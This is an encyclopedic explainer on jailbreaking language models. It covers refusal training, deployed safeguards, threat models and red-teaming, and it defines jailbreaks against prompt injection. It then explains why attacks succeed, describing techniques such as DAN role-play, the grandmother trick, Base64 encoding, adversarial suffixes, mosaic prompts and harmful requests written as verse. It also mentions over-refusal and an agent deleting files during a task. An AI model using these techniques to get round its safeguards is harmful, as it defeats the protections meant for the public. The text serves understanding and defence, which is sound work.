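# Jailbreaking of language models, and the case for treating model safety as a continuing security problem

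## How language models are taught to refuse

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. Developers train the models to answer questions and carry out tasks, but also to refuse some requests, so a chatbot will normally decline to explain how to make a bomb. Trained refusal is one of several safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent harmful answers. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent.

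The word "jailbreak" comes from mobile phones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, trace it to 2007, when George Hotz produced a tool that unlocked the first iPhone from its exclusive carrier, AT&T. Later tools let owners install software that Apple did not control. The survey does not identify a first jailbreak of an AI system. Models released before ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, had few restrictions to bypass, as *The science and art of jailbreaking chatbots* points out. Users soon began telling ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", an imaginary AI with no rules. Such tricks started as an internet joke, according to Dnevnik.hr's *Napad koji ne izgleda kao napad*, a Croatian news report, and companies quickly patched the most obvious gaps. The Indian Express reported in 2026 that researchers have kept finding new gaps since then.

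### From continuing text to following instructions

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather a huge amount of text, including web pages, news stories and computer code, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

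A model at this stage only continues text, so it may well follow a question with five more questions, as a web page might, instead of answering it. It has also learned from whatever the web contains, and with some prompting will describe how to buy illegal firearms.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that turned such models into assistants. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. In the last step, called reinforcement learning, GPT-3 answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training procedure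 adjusted GPT-3's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

None of this taught the model to refuse. It usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, and when told to be as biased as possible it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size without this training. Ouyang's team left refusal for later work but noted that the same techniques could teach it. Newer models can still learn to follow instructions without reliably learning to refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small instruction-trained model, complied with about 70% of a set of clearly harmful requests. Its developer has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot say exactly why.

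### Examples, ratings and written policies

Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests. In its simplest form, developers collect thousands of harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model on the pairs. The model also learns to refuse requests outside the collection, because many harmful requests resemble one another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracks the probability of refusal during this kind of training and finds that it also rises for ordinary prompts, including harmless ones that sound dangerous. Refusing harmless requests is usually called over-refusal.

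Developers use ratings to refine the training examples. Anthropic pays crowd workers to choose between answers, judge their safety and try to provoke bad ones, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company also trains its models to reflect the values set out in a written constitution. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference in the training summary for the next version, released in November 2026.

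*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives a fuller account of how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to follow a written policy. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and every category has a specification of which outputs are safe. The developers place the specification before the prompt, have a model reason about it and answer, and use another model to filter out unsafe answers. Then they remove the specification and train on the remaining prompt, reasoning and answer. The trained model thus learns to produce reasoning about the policy when the policy is not in the prompt.

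Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward made of two scores between 0 and 1. One score, *s*, measures how well the answer keeps to the policy, and the other, *h*, how helpful it is. The reward is their product:

*r = h × s*

Suppose someone asks for something dangerous. A complete answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal is safe but not very helpful, and might receive 0.2. A refusal that explains why and suggests a safe alternative might receive 0.6, so training favours it over the other two. The model learns to answer harmless requests in full, to give only general information where details could be dangerous, and to decline the rest and suggest an alternative.

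OpenAI's previous method rewarded either full compliance or outright refusal, depending on the prompt's apparent intent. Yuan's team found that o3, which was trained this way, answered one request but refused another that asked for exactly the same information in more suspicious words. In a controlled comparison on roughly 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the newer method produced safer answers to requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and did about equally well on openly malicious ones. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and another model did much of the grading.

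All of this training uses far less data than pretraining. The makers of Olmo 3, an open model, publish its training data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts its pretraining at 5.93 trillion tokens and all of its post-training, which includes instruction and safety training, at 45 billion, less than 1% as much. Post-training begins with 2.1 million examples, followed by 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that one of the safety datasets supplies 10,957 of those 2.1 million examples. Little of what a model learns from concerns refusing, but volume is a poor measure of influence because a few examples can change behaviour a great deal.

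### A tendency to produce certain words

Ordinary software can enforce a rule by checking a condition and stopping if the condition holds. A language model contains no such check. As the technology journalist Eva Wolfangel explains in Deutschlandfunk's *Ob ChatGPT oder Claude*, a model has no fixed if-then rules, and the manufacturer's rules and the user's message both reach it as text. What safety training changes is the probability of words. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y₁*, *y₂*, *y₃* and so on, the probability of the whole answer is

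*P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …*

Each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written, so the opening words of an answer strongly affect the rest.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two small chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and a version of Gemma 7B, with versions that had only been pretrained. They found that further training had changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer far more than those of later ones. When given 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model began about 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" about as often. The pretrained versions gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions for Llama and 85.4% for Gemma. When the researchers supplied the first few words of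 a refusal and let the pretrained models continue, these rates fell to between 1% and about 16%, depending on the words. A model with no safety training can finish a refusal because refusals are a familiar pattern in ordinary writing.

Those models are old and small, and developers have changed their methods since, but *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (November 2026) reaches a related conclusion by a different method. In its experiments, training a model on one fixed refusal looks much like training it on one fixed sentence unrelated to safety. In both cases, the model learns to produce a set output whatever the prompt. Training on safe answers written for each prompt does not have this effect. How shallow a refusal is may therefore depend a good deal on how developers write their examples. Researchers can find the parts of a network that matter most for refusal, as the studies reviewed in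 *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) do, but those parts also consist of learned numbers, and *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that later training may change them.

Even a current model does not refuse every harmful request, and how often it refuses depends on the surrounding text. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation), 94.67% of responses were harmless. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's own website, 99.53% were. Failures fell from about one in 19 to about one in 200 with no change to the model's weights. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail. Refusals of harmless requests also rose slightly with the system prompt, from zero to 0.34%.

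### One question on its way through a deployed system

Because trained refusal is only a tendency, companies put other safeguards around the model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 a journalist set off the newly released Claude Fable 5's safety filter with a harmless question, "What is protein?"

Access was limited before anyone read the question, because an ordinary account gets Fable rather than Mythos. These are two forms of one underlying Anthropic model. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to organisations that the company has approved. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) continues this arrangement.

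A classifier, a smaller system that flags or blocks harmful material, then screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead, as it did with the protein question. Developers who connected to the model directly got a refusal. For cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 uses a two-stage check. A probe reads the model's internal signals on all traffic, and only what it flags goes to a larger classifier, which helps decide whether to block the conversation.

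Within days the same question passed the filter. It then goes to the model, which has been trained to refuse unsafe requests. Nothing about protein calls for a refusal, so the model writes an answer, which an output check can then examine. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Anthropic's classifiers check responses as well as prompts, and OpenAI is developing one that monitors a model's internal signals as it writes and can cut an answer short.

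As a last safeguard, companies search their traffic for suspicious patterns after users have read the replies, and they ban accounts that break their terms. Anthropic required every user of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. But the volume of traffic is huge, and companies are wary of shutting out legitimate customers.

Questions like the one about protein are now blocked less often. Early tests of Fable 5.2 recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, and a newer model, Opus 5, answers the biology questions that Fable still blocks. Anthropic's own assessment is that the safeguards remain as strong as before.

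### Who the safeguards have to stop

Whether such a system is good enough depends on who is trying to get past it. Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and money they have.

A curious user with a free account and an evening to spare may resent the restrictions or want to see what happens. This person mostly copies prompts that others have posted online. Developers can read the same posts, so a well-maintained system can block much of what this user tries.

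A criminal with little money has a definite purpose, such as fraud or disinformation, and will keep making attempts, which cost little. The Indian Express reports that in 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 to get harmful responses from six AI models. Their misinformation prompts worked every time on models from Meta and DeepSeek, and more than 80% of the time on those from Google and OpenAI. The $50 presumably doesn't cover the researchers' expertise, and the models are no longer current. But a criminal who fails against a commercial chatbot can also download an open model and remove its safety training, which now takes very little effort.

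A well-funded expert team can spend months on one target, develop its own methods and keep them secret so that no developer fixes the weakness. Anthropic found through its monitoring that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies.

How much an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak also depends on their other skills. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 has reached only CB-1. If so, the people who would gain most from breaking its biological safeguards are moderately trained, and they may or may not be skilled at jailbreaking.

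### Red-teaming

Developers use red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards, to look for weaknesses before such attackers do. The testers may be employees, outside specialists, members of the public competing for a prize, or other AI models. BGR's *Anthropic dares you to try to jailbreak Claude AI* describes an exercise in which more than 180 researchers spent over 3,000 hours across two months attacking a version of Claude protected by classifiers. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, and did not find one. Anthropic had offered them up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got Claude to answer all ten forbidden questions.

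An exercise like this is mainly informative about attackers with similar skill, time and access, so developers commission several kinds. For Fable 5.1, the firm 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts, some automatic and some written by hand, and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a cyberweapon. Gray Swan, another security firm, ran an automated attacker on 200 questions about hacking, half plainly harmful and half with legitimate uses too. The attacker obtained useful information on two questions, both of which had legitimate uses. In four of ten separate sessions, testers obtained a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Each time, a second, weaker model had to supply the critical steps, and Anthropic expects that such models could have done about as much on their own. The company also runs its own automated red-teaming and adds the resulting attacks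 to its classifiers' training data.

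## What counts as a jailbreak

People have to agree on what a jailbreak is before they can count the ones that red-teaming finds. A jailbreak has three parts: a rule set by the developer, an input someone chose to defeat that rule, and an output the rule forbids. If any part is missing, either nothing has gone wrong or there is a different problem, which usually needs a different remedy.

### Rule, input and output

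The developer sets the rule, which may be stricter or looser than the law. One company's chatbot may freely give an answer that another's gives only when jailbroken. A rule can also cover harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company calls this a "safety margin". Anyone who tricks the classifiers into allowing such a request has still jailbroken the system, even if the answer is useless to a criminal.

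The input is everything the model receives. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, includes in it the system prompt, earlier turns of the conversation and tool results, as well as the user's latest message. People who connect to a model directly can often write these parts themselves, including earlier turns that never took place.

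The input must also cause the unsafe response, since models answer some harmful requests anyway. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 264 harmful prompts in plain words, and then versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the resilience gap. Attributing the full 18.65% to jailbreaks would include many answers that the models give anyway. The gap is a net figure, so a technique that makes some responses unsafe and others safe could leave the average unchanged. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the rewritten prompts than to the plain ones, perhaps because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

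Finally, the output must contain what the rule forbids, so a response that agrees to help but offers only generalities does not count. Timm and colleagues labelled 600 jailbreak attempts by hand and counted a response as a success only if it gave specific, usable guidance towards the harmful goal.

### Competing definitions

Anthropic defines jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards", which covers tricks against both classifiers and trained refusal. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, uses a narrower definition, in which a jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training to get content that the model learned to refuse. Under that definition, a user who gets a question past a classifier has not jailbroken the model if it never learned to refuse that question. Anthropic's wording suits deployed systems better because companies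 now rely heavily on classifiers. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) does not specify the type of safeguard and refers only to harmful content that the developer's policy forbids.

Other definitions are much broader. In a June 2024 post, Microsoft uses "jailbreak" for any technique that can make guardrails fail, including attacks by outsiders who plant instructions in documents or emails. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*, from the same month, instead treats "jailbreak" as another name for direct prompt injection, meaning malicious input from the user. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, list prompt injection among the strategies for jailbreaking, along with backdoors, which are secret triggers planted during training. A broad definition is useful to a security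 team that has to fix every kind of attack, but it groups together attacks with different victims.

### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a collection of blog posts by the programmer who coined the term, illustrates the attack with an assistant program that can read and send its owner's email. If a stranger sends a message telling the assistant to forward the latest sales figures, it may well do so, because the model reads its owner's instructions and the stranger's as one stretch of text.

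Here an outsider is the attacker and the assistant's owner is the victim. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, and *Beware EviLLM* (2026) points out that the victim is often unclear. A person who has talked a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison has broken the developer's terms but has not yet hurt anyone.

The defences differ too. Forwarding sales figures is an ordinary task that no safety training forbids, so Willison warns that a filter trained to spot jailbreaks may let the stranger's message through. The possible damage also differs. Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024) quotes Mark Russinovich of Microsoft describing a jailbreak as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. A jailbreak does not by itself give access to another user's data, but prompt injection can, so Microsoft's *Safeguarding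 AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* rates prompt injection as the greater risk. Willison took the same view in 2024, when the most common harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot. That comparison is now out of date, since models can give far more dangerous help with weapons and cyberattacks than they could then.

Security researchers also use the term "direct prompt injection" for cases where users override an application's instructions, for example by getting a translation program to write computer code. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes this from jailbreaking by what the user asks for. A direct injection asks for something that conflicts with one system's instructions, whereas a jailbreak asks for something the model should not provide in any context. A single attack can involve both. *The Promptware Kill Chain*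 (2026) describes how injection gets the attacker's text into the model's input, and a jailbreak in that text then gets the model to do what it would otherwise refuse.

Prompt injection can happen without an attacker. The documentation for one of Willison's programs included a sample prompt telling a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil. Someone built a test chatbot that looked up answers in this documentation, and when they asked it about the meaning of life, it found the sample prompt and replied as a gerbil.

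### Other events that look like jailbreaks

A jailbreak works without changing the model's weights. Removing an open model's safety training does change them, and a plain request is then enough to get harmful output. A developer can block a jailbreak by updating its own service, but it can't update a copy on someone else's computer. Maple and colleagues leave weight modification out of their benchmark. Backdoors fall in between, because they need both tampering during training and a particular input later.

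Some supposed jailbreaks don't break any rules. Anthropic does not intend Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block questions about historical software flaws, or requests to take malware apart and see how it works. An answer to one of these is not proof of a jailbreak, even if the topic sounds dangerous.

A model can also misbehave without being jailbroken. For example, an AI agent might delete a company's files during a harmless task. However bad the damage, this is not a jailbreak, because nobody chose an input to defeat a rule, and a filter for malicious prompts would have had nothing to block.

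Red-teaming is a different case because the testers' inputs are jailbreaks, but nobody misuses the answers. Anthropic runs a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. People who test models without such an invitation are in a less comfortable position. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who discover jailbreaks still have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies.

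### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks behaviour in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous behaviour, but not the core harmful behaviour the company wants to prevent. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks some specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic counts every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor, including one from Amazon researchers that led the US government to impose export controls.

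A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious projects take many steps. Someone trying to make a weapon, for example, has many questions, and a trick that works on only one leaves the rest unanswered. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing the leading companies' models, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting accurate, harmful information over many interactions, rather than a single toxic remark. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, scope is also a factor in the rating framework that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released in November 2026.

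Anthropic's categories have no numerical boundary, but Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain. They test five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber) with 72 requests in each, so a universal jailbreak has to work on about 55 requests in one domain. Half of the requests are technical questions whose answers are dangerous in themselves, and the other half have a plainly harmful purpose.

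A fixed threshold makes models easier to compare, but it can miss techniques that matter. The technical questions in each domain are split equally among six subdomains. A technique that worked on every question in four subdomains and none in the other two would succeed on 67% of the technical questions, and would probably not count as universal. For an attacker interested in only one of those four, it would be about as useful as a universal jailbreak.

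### Fiction, system prompts and professionals

A chatbot can help a novelist write about a poisoner without breaking any rule. A story becomes a jailbreak when someone uses it to get instructions that would work in real life. In one well-known trick, the user asks the model to play a late grandmother who used to recite dangerous recipes at bedtime. Damianakis and Psounis count this as a jailbreak even when there is no application around the model whose instructions it could override. A sincere novelist might receive the same instructions without trying to get around the safeguards. The safeguards would still have failed, and the developer would need to fix them just as urgently, because the next person to send the prompt may want to use the instructions.

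Getting a model to reveal its system prompt is a jailbreak only if a rule forbids revealing it. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not try to stop Claude from disclosing them, so getting Claude to reveal them is not a jailbreak. If a shop tells its support chatbot to keep its instructions secret, that rule comes from the application, not from safety training. Damianakis and Psounis therefore class the leak as prompt injection. Under Microsoft's broader definition, which includes violations of an operator's policies, it could count as a jailbreak.

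Dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, are harder. Security professionals, for example, break into systems with the owners' consent. Anthropic says the difference between such work and a crime is who is doing it and under what authorisation, and neither is visible in the request. Until it has better ways to check, the company intends Fable 5 to block these tasks for everyone. A professional who gets round the block has jailbroken the model, even if the work is lawful. The same person might be able to ask Mythos 5 openly if their employer is an approved organisation.

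Other developers might let a model help anyone who says they are a professional. A truthful user and a liar could then send the same prompt, but only the liar would be getting around the rule. So the text of a prompt is not always enough to tell whether it is a jailbreak.

Timm and colleagues tried to keep such cases out of their tests. They dropped or rewrote technical requests that someone could make harmless by rephrasing, and had two experts rate each one. The experts partly disagreed on chemistry and explosives, perhaps because much of the material also has industrial and educational uses.

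### Permitted parts of a forbidden whole

A user can also split a forbidden task into parts that are each permitted. Kumari lists this among the ordinary ways to jailbreak a model. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls it a mosaic prompt and argues that no check on individual outputs can reliably stop it.

Their main example is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The individual functions of such a program can be harmless, and a user could request them in separate conversations and then combine them. They note that Isaac Asimov used a similar loophole in fiction, where several robots each perform an innocent step and together poison a human.

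The argument can be put formally. Let *P* be the set of texts that the developer permits. A filter *f* examines each text *x* and either passes it or replaces it with a permitted text *x′*, such as a refusal:

*f(x) = x* if *x* is in *P*, and otherwise *f(x) = x′*

Now take a forbidden text *w* that consists of parts *e₁* to *eₙ* and a structure *S*, which is the knowledge of how the parts fit together:

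*w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)*

Every part is in *P*, but *w* is not. The filter checks each part separately and correctly passes it. It never receives *w*, because the user assembles *w* elsewhere, and *S* may exist only in the user's head. A more accurate filter would not help, because this one made no mistake. The developer could also forbid the parts, but ordinary programs need the same functions, and forbidding every component of a forbidden text would eventually mean forbidding the letters of the alphabet.

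Glukhov and colleagues take the argument to an extreme, with a filter that allows only two different outputs. A capable enough model could use them as 0 and 1 to convey any forbidden text, one digit per conversation. To be completely safe, a filter on outputs alone would therefore have to allow just one output, which would make the model useless. This worst case assumes that the model can encode the text without errors and that nothing screens the user's instructions.

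The paper acknowledges a more basic limit on real mosaic prompts, which is that the attacker must know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. Getting the alphabet from a chatbot does not teach anyone how to write ransomware. The danger is greatest where the parts are hard to make but easy to assemble, or where the model will also explain the assembly. Glukhov and colleagues say the practical risk has to be judged case by case.

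Whether a mosaic counts as a jailbreak depends on the developer's rule. If the developer forbids only certain individual answers, the user has broken no rule. If the developer forbids helping anyone to build ransomware, the series of requests is a jailbreak, even though each exchange looks innocent and a programmer writing backup software might send one of the same requests. To detect this, the developer has to monitor what a user does across conversations. Glukhov and colleagues did not analyse such monitoring in detail, but they expected mosaic prompts to work against it. An attacker could evade it by spreading the requests over several accounts or several companies' models.

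## Why safety training can be circumvented

A mosaic prompt can work even if the model handles every request correctly. Most other jailbreaks work because the model mistakenly answers a request it would refuse if the user put it plainly. Developers train against the mistakes they find, but new ones keep turning up, so the cause probably lies in how training works rather than in a few oversights.

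Researchers still use an explanation from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two causes: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

### Competing objectives

A chatbot is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse some requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a jailbreak can make them conflict by creating a situation in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless instruction or producing a very unlikely continuation of the text.

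Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the quantity that training maximises. In the method that Ouyang's team used on GPT-3, this is roughly

*R − β × D + γ × L*

*R* is the reward model's score for an answer. *D* measures how far the model's probabilities have moved since before reinforcement learning, and *L* measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text. The constants *β* and *γ* set the weights of *D* and *L*. These two terms keep the model fluent, but they also make it less safe than it could be where a safe answer would differ too much from its earlier way of writing.

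The reward OpenAI used to train GPT-5 removes one form of the conflict, because a completely unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. But the reward applies only to the prompts used in training, and the model keeps the behaviors it learned in pretraining.

Companies face a similar conflict when they decide what to block. The Indian Express reports that in spring 2026 the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a computer network by describing the work as an authorised test. The loophole was still open weeks after LayerX reported it. Closing it could also have stopped people who really were testing their own networks. Anthropic later chose to block such tasks for all users of Fable 5.

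### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining uses far larger and more varied text than safety training. A model can therefore learn an encoding, a language or a format from the web that never appears in its safety examples. If a harmful request is written in that form, the model may be able to answer it without having learned to refuse it.

The clearest case in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had apparently learned to read Base64 during pretraining, but its safety training data probably contained no text that unusual. The model answered some harmful requests written in Base64 that it refused in English.

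The amount of data may not be the whole explanation. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained models to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher on tasks that included flying a simulated drone and doing office work as an AI agent. The models learned the training tasks about equally well from both teachers, but imitating the safe teacher was much harder on new tasks. Safe behaviour may be inherently harder to generalise because it depends on recognising what is dangerous in each new situation.

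Models also learn to refuse certain wording, even when that wording isn't what makes a request harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful training examples and removed the openly harmful words, leaving ordinary phrases. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they wrongly refused were closer to these leftover phrases than the harmless requests they accepted were. The paper is about over-refusal, but attackers could exploit the same tendency by avoiding the wording that a model has learned to refuse.

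### The 2023 experiments

To test their explanation, Wei and colleagues used it to design new attacks. They tried 30 methods, including four popular prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The first set of requests was 32 harmful prompts taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, so the companies had already had a chance to train against them. The researchers labelled the answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. This is a looser standard than the one Timm and colleagues use.

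Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests and Claude answered none. The most effective single method, a combination of several simpler ones, worked on 94% of the requests for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude. For every request and every model, at least one method worked. The researchers then tried the three best methods on 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three succeeded on 96% of these for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

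Some smaller comparisons are better evidence for the proposed causes. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests when told to begin its answer in an agreeable way, but only 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting. It answered 25% when the prompt banned the usual phrases of refusal, and none when those rules were reversed. Competing objectives would produce such differences, since the prompts in each pair have much the same form and differ mainly in whether they make a refusal unlikely. Encoding the requests in Base64 worked on 34% of them for GPT-4 and 38% for Claude, which is consistent with mismatched generalisation.

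Claude v1.3 also gives an early example of the limits of targeted training. It refused every role-play attack, including ones that worked well on GPT-4, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse them. Other methods still succeeded on every request.

The study could confirm its explanation only indirectly, because neither company had published its models' weights or training data. All three models are long out of date, so the success rates are now of historical interest, but the two causes remain more relevant. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses mismatched generalisation to explain why attacks that a model resists one at a time may succeed in combination, because together they can take a prompt further from anything in the safety data. Wei and colleagues also argued that jailbreaks are inherent in current training methods, which doesn't go as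 far as the mathematical proofs that some attack always exists.

### How the known attacks fit

Several familiar attacks rely mainly on competing objectives. In role-play, the attacker tells the model to answer as a character, so that refusing would mean disobeying the instruction to stay in character. In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with harmless requests and escalates in small steps over many turns, so that each answer follows naturally from the one before. An attacker can also fill the prompt with many example questions followed by compliant answers, which makes another compliant answer the most likely continuation.

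Other kinds of jailbreak rely mainly on mismatched generalisation. Disguise changes the spelling, encoding or style of a request until it no longer resembles the requests in the safety data. Translation can have the same effect, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that safeguards sometimes fail in languages uncommon in a model's training data.

Automated search, in which a program tries many variations and keeps the ones that work, can exploit either cause. One common form searches for an adversarial suffix, a string of characters added to the end of a request. Qi and colleagues explain that the program usually looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, which is a case of competing objectives.

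The strongest attacks in the 2023 study combined both causes, and some attacks are hard to assign to one or the other. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studies harmful prompts that break off before the end. These prompts involve competing objectives, because a sudden refusal conflicts with the model's tendency to finish a text coherently. They also involve a failure of generalisation, because safety training on three types of unfinished prompt did not carry over to the other types, most of which became more vulnerable.

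### Harmful requests in verse

A harmful request can be disguised as a poem. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 harmful requests written as short poems in English and Italian, each sent once to each of 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems, while OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none.

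Hand-written poems may succeed because of the poet's skill, so the researchers also had a model turn 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard benchmark into verse, using the same instructions each time. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% for the prose versions to 43.07% for the verse. The increase varied widely by company. The share rose from 9.90% to 72.04% for DeepSeek's models, from 1.76% to 8.71% for OpenAI's, and from 2.11% to 5.24% for Anthropic's.

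Three of the 25 models also judged the answers, and people checked a sample. One of the three, DeepSeek-R1, had also written the verse versions. An answer counted as unsafe if it gave instructions for causing harm or merely went along with a harmful request, so some of these answers may have been of little use to an attacker. Bisconti and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound, although they cite evidence that AI judges tend to label too many answers unsafe. The comparison between prose and verse is more reliable than either rate alone, because the same judges assessed both.

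The Indian Express reported that poetry had fooled 31 AI systems. That number probably comes from a later study by the same laboratory, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), which tested 31 models with five literary and scholarly styles other than poetry, among them theological debate and bureaucratic prose. The original requests got unsafe answers 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%, ranging from 37% for the least effective style to 65% for the most effective. Anthropic's models again did best, giving unsafe answers to 16.73% of the rewritten requests. Besides changing the style, each rewrite gave the model a demanding task of interpretation or analysis. The results therefore reflect both of the causes in *Jailbroken*, and the study cannot separate their effects.

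The laboratory then investigated why verse works. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso et al., 2026) studied one open model, Qwen3-14B, whose unsafe answers rose from 10.44% to 46.92% when the requests were in verse. The researchers took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, and removed poetic devices from the poems or added them to the prose. No single device was responsible. Removing the rhyme scheme led the model to refuse 5 of the 30 poems, and adding one to the prose produced 7 unsafe answers. All seven were due to word choice rather than the rhyme itself, because the researchers had replaced openly dangerous words with milder synonyms to make the lines rhyme. Outcomes also changed when they moved the dangerous words from the prose into the poems.

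So the model seems to have relied a good deal on particular words, as mismatched generalisation would suggest. The model did distinguish verse from prose. Sorokoletova and colleagues could tell the two apart almost perfectly from its attention patterns, which record how much each part of the prompt influences each new token, but they were much less able to predict whether the answer would be unsafe. The poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average, and length may account for part of the effect.

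### Training that reaches only the first words

Neither cause explains what goes wrong inside the model. One account is that safety training is shallow, meaning it mainly changes how an answer begins. This account is based on what Qi's team found about the first few tokens of an answer.

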